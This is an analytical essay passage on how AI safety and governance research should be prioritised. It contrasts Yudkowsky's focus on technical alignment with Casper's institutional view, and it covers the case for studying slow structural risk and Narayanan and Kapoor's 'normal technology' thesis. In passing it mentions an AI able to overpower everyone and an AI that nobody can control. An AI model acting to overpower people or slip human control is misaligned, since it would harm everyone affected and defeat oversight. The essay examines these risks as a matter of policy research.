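The calculation assumes that governance research can make frontier AI safer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, was deeply sceptical of this in a 2022 online exchange. He thought that building a very capable AI that doesn't kill everyone was a far harder and deadlier problem than any conflict between people or institutions, and that nobody had a reasonable plan for solving it. He also thought that people were turning to governance because it looked less hopeless, and that politicians would ignore their papers. At best, their work might leave the world better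 prepared to use a technical breakthrough if one came.

If Yudkowsky was right, anyone who could see a useful way to work on the technical problem should have done so, and almost nobody should have worked on slow structural risk. One of the people he criticised replied that AI would probably improve more continuously than Yudkowsky expected, so no single system would be able to overpower everyone else, and politics would change a great deal before the most dangerous period. Yudkowsky was also too pessimistic about readers, since witnesses were citing *Frontier AI Regulation* to the US Congress not long afterwards. MIRI's later campaign for a global halt fits his belief that the technical problem is unsolved, but it relies on the governments he had expected to be useless.

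In *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge*, Stephen Casper reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He argued that alignment is enough for safety only if no catastrophe comes from the wider social system and the people who control AI are reliably responsible. He compared AI to nuclear technology, which almost always does what its users want, though nuclear war remains a danger because of institutions rather than engineering. Casper thought technical people had concentrated on alignment partly because they were trained to solve well-defined problems, and that AI companies benefit when the public fears the technology more than it fears the companies.

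One commenter objected that practically every alignment researcher he could think of also talks about governance and races, and that the two kinds of work don't compete, just as a laboratory handling dangerous viruses needs some people to invent containment equipment and others to make sure it is used. Another commenter expected very capable AI to solve most coordination problems within a few decades, so that safety would not be a never-ending struggle. In his replies, Casper said he thought alignment was more likely than not already good enough. That claim is much more doubtful than his point about institutions, which doesn't depend on it.

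Casper's priorities were more capable governments, more transparency and accountability, and better preparation for disasters. If he was right, some technical researchers should have moved to governance, but people already there had less to change. GovAI was working on much of his list, including how society can adapt to harmful uses of AI. Casper cites gradual disempowerment as a possible cause of catastrophe, but nothing on his list specifically addresses wages or the loss of political influence.

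Giving slow structural risk more attention would have required governance researchers to change subjects themselves, as those who see it as the missing piece wanted. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that most of the problems of the Industrial Revolution weren't about steam engines or spinning jennies, and think it would be surprising if misalignment and biological weapons deserved all the attention now. Some critics draw a comparison with William Stanley Jevons, who feared in 1865 that Britain would run out of coal. He concentrated on the first obstacle he could see and missed the effects of continuing to burn fossil fuels, including climate change. The comparison is a good argument for looking further ahead, but it also shows how difficult that is, because Jevons could hardly have foreseen most of those effects, even with more people working on the problem.

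Narayanan and Kapoor are concerned about slow structural risk because they believe AI will change society gradually, as electricity and the internet did. Companies have to turn a new method into products and then reorganise their work around them, which takes decades. Electricity did not noticeably raise productivity until nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factories first had to change their layout. They also cite an August 2024 survey in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

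That survey is old for such a fast-moving technology and predates AI agents that can complete long tasks on their own. An employer can adopt these agents without rebuilding a factory. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply to the essay, suggests that it is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and calls for urgent work on both governance and alignment.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, inequality, concentrated power and the decline of democracy are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence but are "far more important" than the catastrophes that frontier AI researchers study. In that case, more researchers should have studied how people use AI, and fewer should have studied what the most capable models might do. But Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep working and to stay in control of AI, so they give little reason to study a world that no longer needs human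 labour.

Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose licences for powerful models and export controls on chips, because such rules concentrate control of AI. On this view, the licences that *Frontier AI Regulation* considered would have increased a slow structural risk. Their own approach would spread power more evenly by making powerful models widely available, but they acknowledge that it could also release an AI that nobody can control.
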